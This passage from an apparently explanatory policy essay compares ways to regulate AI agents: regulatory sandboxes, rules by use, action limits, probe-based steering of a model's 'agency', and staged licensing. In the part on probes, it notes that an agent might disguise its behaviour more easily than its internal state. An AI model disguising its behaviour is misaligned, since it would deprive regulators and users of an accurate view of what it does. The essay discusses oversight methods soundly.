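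Favouritism is another danger. Knight and Mitchell warn that privileges for selected companies can encourage cronyism. The president appoints the director of the White House office, so a company might seek a waiver through political support instead of a good safety plan. The office would coordinate with the agencies that wrote the rules, but it doesn't inspect medicines or vehicles itself. An expert agency would be better placed to judge whether, for example, a physician still needs to approve each decision.

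Nabil identifies fragmented regulation as a particular obstacle to federal sandboxes. The bill addresses this, since a single office could spare a company from negotiating separately with each agency. It could also offer relief that states can't. Utah, for example, has no power over federal rules on medicines. But federal sandboxes have depended heavily on who is in power. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau created two in 2019, and the next administration let one expire in 2022. A company whose business relied on a waiver would risk losing it after a change of administration.

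The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting harm is longer than the 24 hours that Utah gives Nolla. The bill's value for staged autonomy would depend mostly on what a company had to prove to renew a waiver. Five two-year periods could work as five stages if renewal required independent evidence of good results, but if it required only another application, the bill would exempt companies without staging their autonomy.

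Congress has made little visible progress on Cruz's bill. In May 2026, Legisletter still listed its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it, and it is unclear whether the bill has moved since. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Other ways to control an agent

Even if all four premises held, another instrument might work better than permitting autonomy by stages. Regulators could, for example, write rules for each use, so that every company doing a given task has the same duties. The AI Act does this when it classifies software that filters job applicants as high-risk whoever makes it. If a rule is out of date, the regulator changes it for everyone, which avoids favoring particular companies. But the regulator has to write the new rule before it has seen many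 agents at work, and a mistake in the rule affects everyone at once.

Limits on what an agent can do, such as payment caps and restricted accounts, keep errors small even when reviewers are careless. They matter most to people who share Mitchell and colleagues' concern about agents that write their own code. But such limits don't give an agent permission to do work that the law reserves for a physician, and a regulator learns little from them about how well people supervise agents.

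Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose controlling the tendencies of the model itself. They divide what they call agency into how rigidly an agent keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without checking with people, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Only the second is close to autonomy as defined here. Agency in their sense also differs from an agent's action space, since an agent with very few tools could still pursue its goal stubbornly.

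Their method relies on the numbers that a language model computes internally as it works. Engineers would run the model through many multi-step scenarios and train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from those numbers how independently the model is acting. A second probe would supply a direction, v, in which to push the numbers, h, to make the model more or less independent:

h ← h + αv

The regulator or developer would choose a target between −1 and 1, and a controller would adjust α, the strength of the push, until the first probe's reading reached the target. Boddy and Joseph compare this to a volume dial. Turning the dial down ought to make the refund agent consult the clerk more often. Their proposal builds on earlier work in which researchers read and altered a chatbot's internal picture of its user, including traits such as age and education.

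Regulators could then require tests at standard levels, set a lower maximum for sensitive fields, and forbid any agent above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings. Boddy and Joseph favour looking inside the model mainly because they think an agent might disguise its behaviour more easily than its internal state. If they are right, the method could detect problems that no reviewer would see in the agent's output, and a ceiling could apply during development, which a deployment sandbox doesn't cover.

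The dial is still only a proposal, and the paper proposing it acknowledges that it needs empirical validation across different fields and types of agent. A probe might respond to confident wording instead of real independence. A company that rents its model from another developer usually can't access the model's internal numbers, so that developer would have to cooperate. The dial also only changes how likely an agent is to act independently, whereas a payment service that holds every refund above $200 enforces a rule. Even a good dial would therefore supplement approval requirements, and no regulator should rely on it yet.

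Allen finds ordinary licensing more promising. She quotes the 2019 report's suggestion that regulators make licences proportional to risk, with lighter duties for smaller or safer businesses. Any company that qualifies can get such a licence, whereas a sandbox helps only the companies it admits. She also prefers what Michael Hsu, a former American banking regulator, called "taming" a technology, which means making it meet regulatory standards even if this slows it down.

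California's permits for self-driving cars show that licensing can also be done in stages, with every company following the same sequence and none needing an individual exemption.

| Instrument | Outdated rules | Innovation | Learning | Early harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sandbox | Suspends them for chosen companies | May help participants, with disputed evidence | Detailed, but from a few volunteers | Small if it grows with the number of cases |
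| Rules by use | Changes them for everyone | Same terms for all companies | Little before the rule applies | Can affect many people at once |
| Limits on action space | Leaves them in place | Restricts agents that need powerful tools | Little about human review | Low for each error |
| Limits on agency | Leaves them in place | Unknown | Comparable tests, if the probes work | Unknown |
| Staged licensing | Needs a new rule first | Open to every company that qualifies | Detailed, from every licence holder | Small if it grows with the number of cases |

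Staged licensing does at least as well as a sandbox on most of these counts, but it requires enough knowledge to write the conditions. California could draw on a decade of test data, whereas nobody had comparable data about prescription software when Utah began. A sandbox is most useful when such data is missing. Once a pilot has produced it, Utah could set conditions under which any company's software may renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets, or decide that a physician must keep approving each renewal. Either decision would apply to Doctronic and its competitors alike.
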